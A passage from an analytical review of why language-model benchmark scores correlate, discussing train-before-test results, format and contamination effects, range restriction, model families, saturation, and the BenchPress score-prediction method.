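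The evidence in people is mixed. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) followed 227 children and found, as an earlier study had, that vocabulary and reasoning each helped the other develop. But if abilities keep reinforcing one another, the general factor should grow stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) found only a weak increase up to about age ten in data on 5,200 people, and much or all of that increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age.

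Mutualism is only an analogy for language models until someone tests it on them. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without, say, computer code, and compare their scores in other subjects. But sampling theory also predicts some effect on those scores, because practice on one task improves elements that other tasks use. The experiment might therefore fail to distinguish the two theories, though it would distinguish both from the contingent world.

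### Unequal preparation for the tests

Models also differ in how much they have been trained for a given test. A model trained on many multiple-choice science questions will do well on a benchmark of such questions, even if it is otherwise mediocre. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove these differences by giving every model the same preparation.

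They used 61 models with at most 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. Their 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least 1,000 training examples. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then scored each copy on the same benchmark's separate test questions and compared the results with those of the original models.

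Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks' rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before the preparation to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

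| Result | Original models | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| First component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Second component, all models | 13% | 7% |
| First component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

By these figures, the participation ratio for all models drops from about 2.0 to 1.3. The score matrix is then close to rank one, so multiplying one number per model by one weight per benchmark nearly reproduces the whole table. The model's number tends to be higher for models with more training compute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unequal preparation creates some of the apparent extra dimensions in ordinary scores.

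Zhang and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuning itself had made the models alike. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on texts from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. For base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the common dimension seems to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text but better at benchmarks.

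This is the most direct evidence on why scores move together, since Zhang and colleagues changed a suspected cause instead of just adjusting for it. But all the models are small by current standards, and most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in the fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Equal preparation might not have produced agreement on those six.

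After equal preparation, a score measures how well a model could do with some training, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential, rather than how well it does now. A model already trained on hacking is better at hacking today than a model with the same potential that has not been. So even if the extra dimensions in ordinary scores come from training choices, they can still be real differences in what the models can do.

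### Formats, shared data and leaked questions

Benchmarks may also correlate because they share a source or a question format. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, compared 32 models on 88 benchmarks, including MMLU subjects and BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. Correlations were significantly higher between benchmarks from the same collection and between benchmarks with the same question format. This effect was stronger than that of subject matter. For example, MMLU's history tests correlated more strongly with its chemistry tests than with a history benchmark from another collection. Jensen and Eysenck similarly complained about unrelated tests that correlate strongly, and here part of the correlation evidently comes from the form of the questions.

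Wu and colleagues also looked for a measure of overlap that format does not affect. For each benchmark, they searched a huge body of ordinary text for the words whose perplexity best predicted the models' scores, and then compared these "signatures" between benchmarks. The effects of collection and format disappeared, but so did most of the correlation, which averaged 0.285 for pairs of benchmarks with the same purpose and 0.087 for other pairs. Noise may partly explain these low figures, because a search through billions of words with only 32 models will find many words that predict the scores by chance.

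They suggest several causes for the format effect, including fine-tuning, contamination (benchmark questions in the training data) and skills that all the tests require, but they did not investigate any of them. Krakauer names overlapping internet text as a possible cause of the positive manifold, also without measuring it. Shared text could contribute if some models have learned more from it than others. It can't be the whole explanation, because text that every model has learned equally well would make the models alike without making benchmarks correlate.

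The role of distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, is also conjecture. If the trained models copied the strengths and weaknesses of the originals, a score matrix would contain more near-copies, even among models from different developers. That could strengthen or weaken the correlations between benchmarks, depending on which models were popular to distill from.

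The effect of contamination on the correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models have seen which questions. Suppose the true scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points each. If half of the models have seen the questions of both and gain 20 points on each, the correlation rises to 0.5. A leak that affects only one benchmark weakens any existing correlation. If a random half of the models gained 20 points on that benchmark, a true correlation of 0.73 would fall to 0.52. If every model gains equally, the correlation doesn't change.

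Because of this last possibility, stable rankings are not a reliable sign of clean data. Zhu describes a price index for AI models based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998), but it shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. An error can therefore distort the apparent rate of progress while barely changing the order of the models.

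### What could break the correlations?

The explanations differ most in what they imply for future models.

| If the correlations come from | They would weaken when |
|---|---|
| Size and training data | Models are equally large, or progress comes from specialised training |
| One general ability | Differences in that ability become small compared with other differences |
| Many abilities developed together | Developers specialise or can no longer afford to improve everything |
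| Overlapping elements | All models master the elements that benchmarks share |
| Abilities that help one another | Training on one ability stops improving the others |
| Common formats or leaked questions | Testers use new formats and private questions |

Correlations between benchmarks could fall abruptly even if no model gets worse at anything. In the sampling model, suppose two benchmarks each use 100 elements and share 73 of them. Once every model has mastered 50 of the shared elements, those 50 no longer produce differences between models. Each benchmark then has 50 elements that still vary, 23 of them shared, and the correlation falls from 0.73 to 0.46. In the mutualism example, reducing m from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the correlations from 0.67 to 0.12.

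Burnham expects broad progress to continue even in the contingent world for as long as developers can pay to add training data for every task that matters to customers. But they would have to pay for each improvement separately. If money ran short or customers began to prefer specialised models, benchmark scores that had moved together for years could diverge. In the deep world, spending on one profitable skill would continue to improve the others, including skills that nobody had intended to develop.

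Krakauer already sees signs of specialisation. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers were mostly scaling up similar designs. It accounted for 64% among the four models from late 2024 onwards, after developers began training models to reason at length. But the earlier group has only eight models, so the comparison cannot show that the correlations have begun to weaken.

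## How much does the answer depend on which models and benchmarks are included?

It depends heavily on both. The same benchmarks can appear to have one dimension when the models range from very weak to very strong, and several when the models are about equally capable. The *ADELE technical blog* says published factor counts disagree mostly because the models under study keep changing and because researchers use sets of benchmarks too narrow to cover all cognitive tasks.

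### Pooling weak and strong models

Here are invented scores for six models on two benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Story reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Weak 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Weak 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Strong 1 | 60 | 80 |
| Strong 2 | 70 | 70 |
| Strong 3 | 80 | 60 |

Within both the group of three weak models and the group of three strong ones, the correlation between mathematics and story scores is −1, because the models that are better at mathematics are worse at stories. Across all six models the correlation is +0.71, because every strong model scores higher than every weak one on both benchmarks.

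The effect follows a simple formula. Suppose half the models are weak and half are strong. Within each half, every benchmark has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r. If the strong half scores d points higher on average on every benchmark, pooling the halves adds d²/4 to each variance and the same amount to each covariance. The correlation becomes

(r + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4).

The table applies this to twelve benchmarks with r = 0.3.

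| Gap between the halves (d) | Correlation | First component's share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 36% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 49% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 68% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 87% | 1.3 |

Every row uses the same benchmarks. The number of independent indicators they provide, measured by the participation ratio, can be six or little more than one, depending only on how far apart the two groups of models are.

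Benchmarks correlate less when the models are closer in ability. If one ability accounts for 0.73 of each benchmark's variance and factors specific to that benchmark account for the other 0.27, the benchmarks correlate at 0.73. Among models whose abilities have half the standard deviation, the ability contributes a quarter as much variance, about 0.18, and the correlation drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.27) = 0.40. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the original, the correlation drops to 0.14.

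Both figures can be correct because they apply to different comparisons. The wide-range correlation indicates whether a much newer model will probably be better on both benchmarks, while the narrow-range correlation indicates whether this month's best model on one benchmark will also be the best on the other.

Epoch AI contrasts METR's time-horizon data, which span 2019 to 2025, with Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories and covers only models released since December 2024. Over a period that short, benchmarks can disagree about the order of some models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* attributes some of the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath partly to long time spans, though current models do differ on FrontierMath. The median correlation of 0.73 in Epoch AI's data may therefore overstate how well benchmarks agree about models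 released at the same time.

The agreement doesn't disappear over a shorter period, though. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected scores for 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026. SWE-bench Verified (coding) and GPQA Diamond (science) correlated at 0.72. The correlation was 0.65 in a stricter set of 23 models that excluded unverified scores and repeated settings.

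### A correlation that changes sign

Two benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard behave much like the six-model example. MATH contains competition math problems, and MuSR tests reasoning about long stories. *BenchScope* found a rank correlation of +0.50 between them across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 models, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54. The subset contains the models with public scores for the separate parts of each benchmark and over-represents well-known models. All fifteen pairs of the leaderboard's six benchmarks correlate positively in the full set, but six pairs correlate negatively in the subset, with intervals that exclude zero.

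*BenchScope* attributes the reversal largely to model size. The full leaderboard mixes small and large models, and large ones tend to do better on both tests. In the subset, 161 of the 188 models have at least 14 billion parameters, so size does less to make the two tests rank models similarly.

The figures suggest that size plays a smaller role. Adjusting for it lowers the correlation in the full set from +0.50 to +0.32, based on the 3,502 models of known size. In the subset, the same adjustment leaves the correlation almost unchanged at −0.63, so the gap between the two samples shrinks only from 1.14 to 0.95. Size may have effects that a simple adjustment misses, but something else about the 188 models probably matters too. *BenchScope* suggests that the cause could be how the sample was formed or differences in training style. The negative correlation is also much stronger among models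 of 14 to 35 billion parameters (−0.68) than among larger ones (−0.30), possibly because larger models have enough capacity to be good at both.

The sign matters to anyone who averages the two scores. If two standardised scores correlate at ρ, their average correlates with each of them at

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

*BenchScope* proves that no other pair of positive weights gives a higher correlation with both scores. The formula gives 0.87 for the full leaderboard, so the average summarizes both benchmarks well. For the 188 models it gives 0.42, so the average summarizes both poorly.

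### Weak, middling and strong models

*BenchScope* also sorted the 4,576 models by their average score on the six benchmarks and calculated the participation ratio for 500 neighbouring models at a time. The ratio was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 among fairly strong ones and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Rescaling every benchmark to a variance of 1 within each group of 500 made the downward trend stronger, so a shrinking spread of scores does not explain it. In repeated random samples, the ratio averaged 1.08 higher for the strongest models than for the fairly strong ones, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.35.

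*BenchScope* concludes that scores become more positively correlated as models improve, and that the strongest models then diverge because their developers emphasise different things, such as reasoning or following instructions. The second conclusion is plausible, but the first is doubtful because of how *BenchScope* sorted the models.

Models in the same group have similar averages, so a model that scores above the others on one benchmark tends to score below them on another. If every model had the same average across two benchmarks, the benchmarks would correlate at −1. Their participation ratio would be 1, as it would if they agreed perfectly, because the calculation squares the correlations. With six benchmarks of equal variance, the correlations would average −0.2 if every model had the same average. A ratio of 1.40 could therefore come from a trade-off, for example between following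 instructions and everything else. The effective number clearly varies with the strength of the models, but these results don't establish that benchmarks agree most where that number is lowest.

### Relatives are not separate observations

Many rows of a score matrix describe models that descend from one another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Developers had trained only six of them from scratch and had fine-tuned the others from those six, either directly or through intermediate models. The study treats any two models with a common ancestor as dependent, so its 21 models form six independent groups.

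Related models tend to produce similar text and make the same mistakes. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from population genetics, treating the words a model produces in a given context like the variants of a gene. Its family trees recover known relationships between models, and the same comparisons help predict benchmark scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they had the same developer or base architecture.

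The choice of test questions can also raise or lower the scores of related models together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports how the results of ten fine-tuned variants of one small Qwen model vary when the test questions are resampled. With all questions pooled, the median correlation between variants was 0.89 for full fine-tuning and 0.85 for LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. For a composite score, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.42, still far from the zero expected if the results varied independently.

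Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the design effect. If each cluster has m members that correlate at c, the variance of an overall average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule, and results within a rule correlate at about 0.90. This correlation reduces the effective number of questions by a factor of about 40 (the design effect), so the benchmark's thousands of questions provide only as much information as roughly 130 independent ones.

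The formula also applies to models. With 500 models in 25 families of 20 and a correlation of 0.8 within families, the design effect is 16.2, so the 500 models count as 31 independent models for estimating an average. For the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks, c is the product of their two within-family correlations, here 0.64, and the effective number of models is 38. Chance correlations between the benchmarks would then usually lie within ±0.32, compared with ±0.09 for 500 independent models. An analyst who ignores the families could therefore easily mistake a chance correlation for an extra factor.

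Different settings of the same model are even more closely related, because they share all their weights. Epoch AI merges a model's reasoning settings into one row and takes the best score on each benchmark. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which extends Epoch AI's index to four abilities, instead gives each setting its own row.

Including the same model at several reasoning settings doesn't always make benchmarks look more alike. Amin reports, for example, that a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's GPQA score by 7.8 points relative to what its SWE-bench score predicted. Including several settings like that would add variation in one direction, which could look like a second factor.

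Zhu checked the effect of repeated settings in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Keeping one row per base model removed only 7 of the 96 rows but raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. Such a large increase from removing so few rows suggests that the share is unstable, so we can learn little from this check about the effect of repeated settings.

### The rise and fall of the general factor

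Krakauer compared groups of models from successive periods to see whether the general factor has changed over time. The 39 models date from February 2019 to December 2025. The table shows results for the models that had scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, four of the 14 benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 21% |
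| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 6% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 10% |
| From late September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 35% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to growing specialisation, in tool use and code as well as in reasoning at length.

The last row is the weakest part of the evidence. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, but on the usual scale it is 1.41, which is closer to the cutoff of 1 that Kaiser's rule uses to count a dimension. The reported eigenvalues add up to 5.33, although four standardised benchmarks have a total variance of only 4. The calculation divides by the number of models, n, in one step and by n − 1 in another, which multiplies every eigenvalue by n / (n − 1). With four models, this makes each eigenvalue a third too large.

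Even an eigenvalue of 1.41 means little here. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so at most three eigenvalues can be above zero. Since the eigenvalues add up to 4, three nonzero ones would average 1.33, only slightly below 1.41. The inflation doesn't affect the shares in the table, so they are safer to compare across periods.

The 64% is also compatible with chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, the first component reached 64% of the variance in about one shuffle out of twenty. With only four models, it would do so more often. Given this figure, the benchmarks could have become completely unrelated or could still have been strongly related. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and calls the second dimension suggestive.

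The two middle periods, with seven models each, provide somewhat better evidence. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one. Krakauer considers this a real divergence, because release dates vary little within such short periods. But with seven models, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so chance could produce a fall of this size. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the top models to differ.

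Pooling the periods hides the decline almost completely. When Krakauer added models in order of release and recalculated each time, the first component's share on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%, and it was 93% with all 22 models. The share is 64% for the last four models alone, but adding them to the 18 weaker models released before them barely changes the pooled figure.

To see how much of the general factor reflects progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed what was left. The lines accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. For the 19 models with all five scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, so progress over time explains only part of the agreement. The adjustment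 can mislead anyone tracking changes in capability over time, because it removes real progress along with everything else that varies with date.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with seven of them negative. The negative average is mostly a result of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after its removal each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero. If the remaining scores have equal variance across benchmarks, their correlations must average about −0.25. The positive correlations between MATH and GPQA (+0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (+0.53) are more informative, and might reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work.

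### Can one factor still dominate in 2026?

One factor still dominates Zhu's twelve benchmarks from July 2026. The first component explains 79% of the variance, about the same share as for Krakauer's models from mid-2024, so the general factor does not seem to have kept weakening since then.

The range of models tested could explain why the two results differ. Zhu sorted a larger set of 409 model configurations into a cluster of 302 weaker, mostly older ones, with an average index score of 13.7, and a cluster of 107 stronger ones, with an average of 37.1. Pooling two groups like these raises every correlation. Krakauer's last four models were much closer together in date and strength. Models of similar strength could have become more specialised while the gap between strong and weak models stayed wide enough to keep one factor dominant. Krakauer's four benchmarks are also older and easier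 than most of Zhu's.

The best test would use a few dozen unrelated models from the 2026 leaderboard, released within a few months of one another, and only benchmarks that still separate them. A first component of around 60% would support Krakauer's account, while one near 80% would suggest that the 64% came from the tiny sample. Zhu's adjustment for release date approximates part of this test. It lowered the first factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, which is too wide to show which explanation is right.

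### When benchmarks stop separating models

A benchmark can only reveal a dimension if the models' scores on it differ. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of a benchmark's ability to distinguish reliably between the top models. Their index is

e^(−R²),

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text-only benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

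The count of saturated benchmarks depends on how one estimates the noise. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks don't distort the results. Suppose the top model scores 92% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth scores 90%. The saturation index is then 0.93 (very high), but it would be 0.09 (low) with the actual number of questions. They found that the two versions rank benchmarks similarly (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

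A saturated benchmark can hide a real dimension of ability. The five best coding models in Amin's data are within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, although their GPQA scores span 9.1 points. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If these five models differ in coding ability, an analysis with no other coding benchmark could hardly detect it.

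Saturation can also create a false dimension. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability, each with its own random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benchmarks correlate at 100 / (100 + 4) = 0.96. If nearly all models are close to the maximum and the standard deviation of their true scores shrinks to 1 point, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. The benchmarks then seem to measure different abilities, although most of the remaining variation in scores is noise.

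For individual pass/fail tasks, saturation can lower the effective number instead. *BenchScope* found that the participation ratio for SWE-bench Verified fell by 28% as coding agents went from solving 25% of the tasks to 66%. The decline disappeared when *BenchScope* used only the 70 tasks whose variance had hardly changed. So the decline probably came from tasks becoming too easy to separate the agents, not from a change in the agents' range of abilities.

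Old benchmarks that testers no longer run cause a related problem. One of the four abilities in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* is "Legacy QA", which rests mainly on older question-answering tests. Testers last ran the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and most of those models scored around 90%. The researchers regard the results on this axis as largely an artefact of the data. A factor can therefore appear partly because of when testers ran certain benchmarks, even if it doesn't reflect a separate ability.

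### Benchmarks and test-takers that studies leave out

An analysis cannot find an ability that none of its benchmarks measures. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component would probably not appear in an analysis of written examinations alone, because it depends largely on agentic and visual benchmarks. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only candidate benchmark with images, because requiring it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. This was reasonable, but Zhu's single factor therefore describes only performance on text.

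Studies of models that process images find more variety. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports six factors, which separate, for example, reading text in an image from multi-step reasoning. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) compared ten categories of visual reasoning and found correlations from 0.44 to 0.97, with the highest between inductive and deductive reasoning. Three-dimensional reasoning, Sudoku and working out where a photograph was taken correlated less with the other categories. All the correlations were positive, so even these tasks share a common factor.

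Models can answer many questions on some image benchmarks without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) describes tests in which models saw only the text of each question and still answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, which is about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The wording of some questions reveals the answer, and others need only general knowledge. Scores on such benchmarks partly repeat what text benchmarks already measure, so a list can include several image benchmarks and still provide little information about how well models see.

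The choice of test-takers can also hide a dimension, even when the benchmarks that could reveal it are included. Most people score almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI but near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, and a single scale can't produce both orders. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds nine groups of people to the table of scores and therefore replaces the single scale with four abilities, which predict left-out scores much better. The four abilities are far from certain, because only 6% of the table's cells contain a score. Without extra assumptions about the order of the human groups and about progress within model families, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

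## Can a few benchmarks predict the rest, and what do they miss?

For a typical model, a few benchmark scores predict most of the others to within about five points. The predictions are least reliable for models unlike any earlier ones, which are also the models most likely to warrant a warning.

Checking whether some benchmark scores predict others is a more practical test of redundancy than counting factors. If we can accurately predict a model's score on a benchmark from its other scores, running that benchmark adds little information, however we count factors.

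### How BenchPress fills in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a program that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from whichever ones are available. It learns from the matrix described earlier, which holds 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. About four in five of them come from developers' own publications.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two signs that this matrix has rank 2, meaning that two numbers per model and two weights per benchmark nearly reproduce it. One is that two factors predict hidden scores best, as mentioned earlier. To check that the program wasn't just copying the scores of a near-identical model, they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each of them from older models plus two-thirds of its own scores. Two factors still did best on the scale that BenchPress uses, though on raw percentages one, two and three factors did about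 equally well.

The other sign comes from blocks of the matrix that have no gaps.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These blocks are good evidence for one dominant dimension but weak evidence for exactly two, because the second component explains only 6% to 13% of the variance. The blocks are also so small that, even if the scores were random, two components would explain at least half of the variance with four benchmarks and at least 40% with six models.

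To make a prediction, BenchPress first replaces each percentage score with its log-odds. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. It then standardises each benchmark and predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall average + a_m + c_b + u_m1 v_b1 + u_m2 v_b2.

Here a_m is the model's distance from the overall average, and c_b is the benchmark's. The u terms are the model's values on two factors, and the v terms are the benchmark's weights on them. The program starts with random weights and finds the model values that best fit the known scores. It then holds those values fixed while it improves the weights, and repeats both steps. A penalty on large numbers keeps it from fitting noise. Finally, it converts the result back to a percentage. Suppose a benchmark's log-odds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation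 of 1. If a model is 0.8 above average overall and the factors add 0.3, its predicted log-odds are 1.1, which is a score of 75%.

BenchPress describes each model by three numbers: its average level and its values on two factors. The tests that favoured two factors used a simpler method without a separate average, so "rank 2" slightly understates how many numbers the final program uses per model.

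### How accurate are the predictions?

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, their method, BenchPress, predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. That is roughly half the error from guessing the benchmark's average for every model, which is about 10 points. No method could remove all of the remaining error, because repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. A rerun on a larger set of scores from August 2026, covering 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.4 points.

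An error in points means little unless it is compared with the error from a simple guess. On scores from the HELM collection, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, but guessing each benchmark's median score gave an error of only 4.1 because the models differed less on those tests.

Some predictions also miss by much more than the median error. A prediction interval must be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. BenchPress is better at ordering models that clearly differ, and it correctly orders two models 92% of the time when their scores on a benchmark are at least five points apart. It is worse at identifying the top models, which matter most to anyone watching for dangerous capabilities. On a typical benchmark, its predicted top tenth of models included only 72% of the true top tenth.

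Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, almost the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points with them. The names may have helped by indicating what the benchmarks test, or they may have let GPT-5.5 recall leaderboard scores it had memorised, in which case the improvement isn't prediction.

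### Five benchmarks instead of 133

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the most useful benchmarks to run by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most reduced the prediction error. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming-contest rating, MMLU-Pro and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. When BenchPress was given only a model's scores on these five, its median error was 3.93 points. With a cheaper set of five, it was 4.55.

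Both figures are too optimistic as forecasts for a new model, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes using the same scores they used to measure the error. They acknowledge this and advise repeating the selection whenever the matrix changes. Their calculation also counts the probes' own scores as predictions with zero error. Five benchmarks can supply up to 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. If 16% of the errors are zero for this reason, the overall median is only about the 40th percentile of the errors on scores that were actually predicted.

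A stricter test covered 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. To predict each model's scores, BenchPress used only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores, picked at random. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Because this test used no specially chosen probes, 4.83 is a better estimate of the error for new models than 3.93.

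The figure for ten known scores is much less informative, because known scores again count as zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in all. With ten of them known, the median of the 21 errors is the eleventh smallest, which is the smallest of the eleven real errors. It was 0.5 points, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the other ten predictions. Counting known scores as zero error matters least for the three models with more than 60 scores each, whose median errors with ten known scores were between 4.2 and 5.7 points.

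### Dependence on familiar models

BenchPress's typical error varies by a factor of about 40 across models. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the data and predicted the scores again. Errors rose when they removed models with scores very similar to the target model's, or benchmarks that correlated strongly with the target benchmark. Errors also rose when they fitted BenchPress to the oldest third of the models instead of the middle third. Removing all benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference. BenchPress therefore relies mainly on similar models and correlated benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that it cannot reliably predict a model's scores when the matrix contains no similar model.

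Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data, 127 correlate at 0.85 or more (in either direction) with at least one other. Some of these correlations rest on only five models, which makes them weaker evidence of redundancy. With five models, an unrelated benchmark has about a 7% chance of reaching 0.85, and at least one of twenty unrelated benchmarks would reach it about three times in four. GDPval, a test of professional work, correlates at 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web-searching agents. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution against reading anything into that pair, because the five models scored on both are all frontier models whose scores mostly reflect overall strength.

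### When new models are better than old ones

BenchPress isn't meant for predicting a strong model's scores from weaker models alone. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, examined that situation in a related task, estimating a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. The table shows the average error in points for four of them.

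| Method | New models like the known ones | New models better than the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For the middle column, Zhang and colleagues treated a random three-quarters of the models as known and predicted the rest. For the last column, they treated the weaker half as known and predicted the top 30%.

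The regression learns from the known models how answers to the 50 questions relate to the full score. It predicts the scores of similar models much more accurately than a plain average does. For models better than those it learned from, it is far less accurate than the average, probably because it pulls its estimates towards the scores it has already seen. Using more questions barely helps, evidently because the error comes from the rule it learned from weaker models. With 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average.

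Augmented inverse propensity weighting still works because it uses predictions only to judge whether the sampled questions are unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model answers 80% of the sample correctly, and its predicted accuracy is 73% on the sampled questions and 76% on the rest. The sample then looks three points harder than the rest, so on a large benchmark the method raises the estimate to about 83%. If every prediction were ten points lower, the difference would still be three points and the estimate would not change. Even so, for better models the method's error was on average only 13% lower than that of a plain average of the sample.

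The 13.6-point figure does not apply to BenchPress, which predicts whole benchmarks from one another. Its test on 27 newly released models showed no such collapse, but these models were not necessarily better than older ones, since they included small models such as GPT-4.1 nano. BenchPress also cannot make the correction just described for a benchmark that nobody has run on the new model, because there are no sampled answers to compare with the predictions.

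Running a random part of a benchmark is therefore a cheap alternative to skipping it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the plain average of 50 questions had an error of under five points, roughly the same as BenchPress's median error, and the error did not grow for stronger models. Sampling works less well for benchmarks that consist of a few long, expensive tasks, as many agent benchmarks do.

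### Sets chosen for prediction leave out the unusual

The benchmarks that best predict the others can be poor choices for detecting something new. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) compared ways of choosing small sets of benchmarks on eleven score matrices. The recommended method, facility location, takes every benchmark's highest correlation with any benchmark in the chosen set, counting negative correlations as zero, and tries to maximize the sum.

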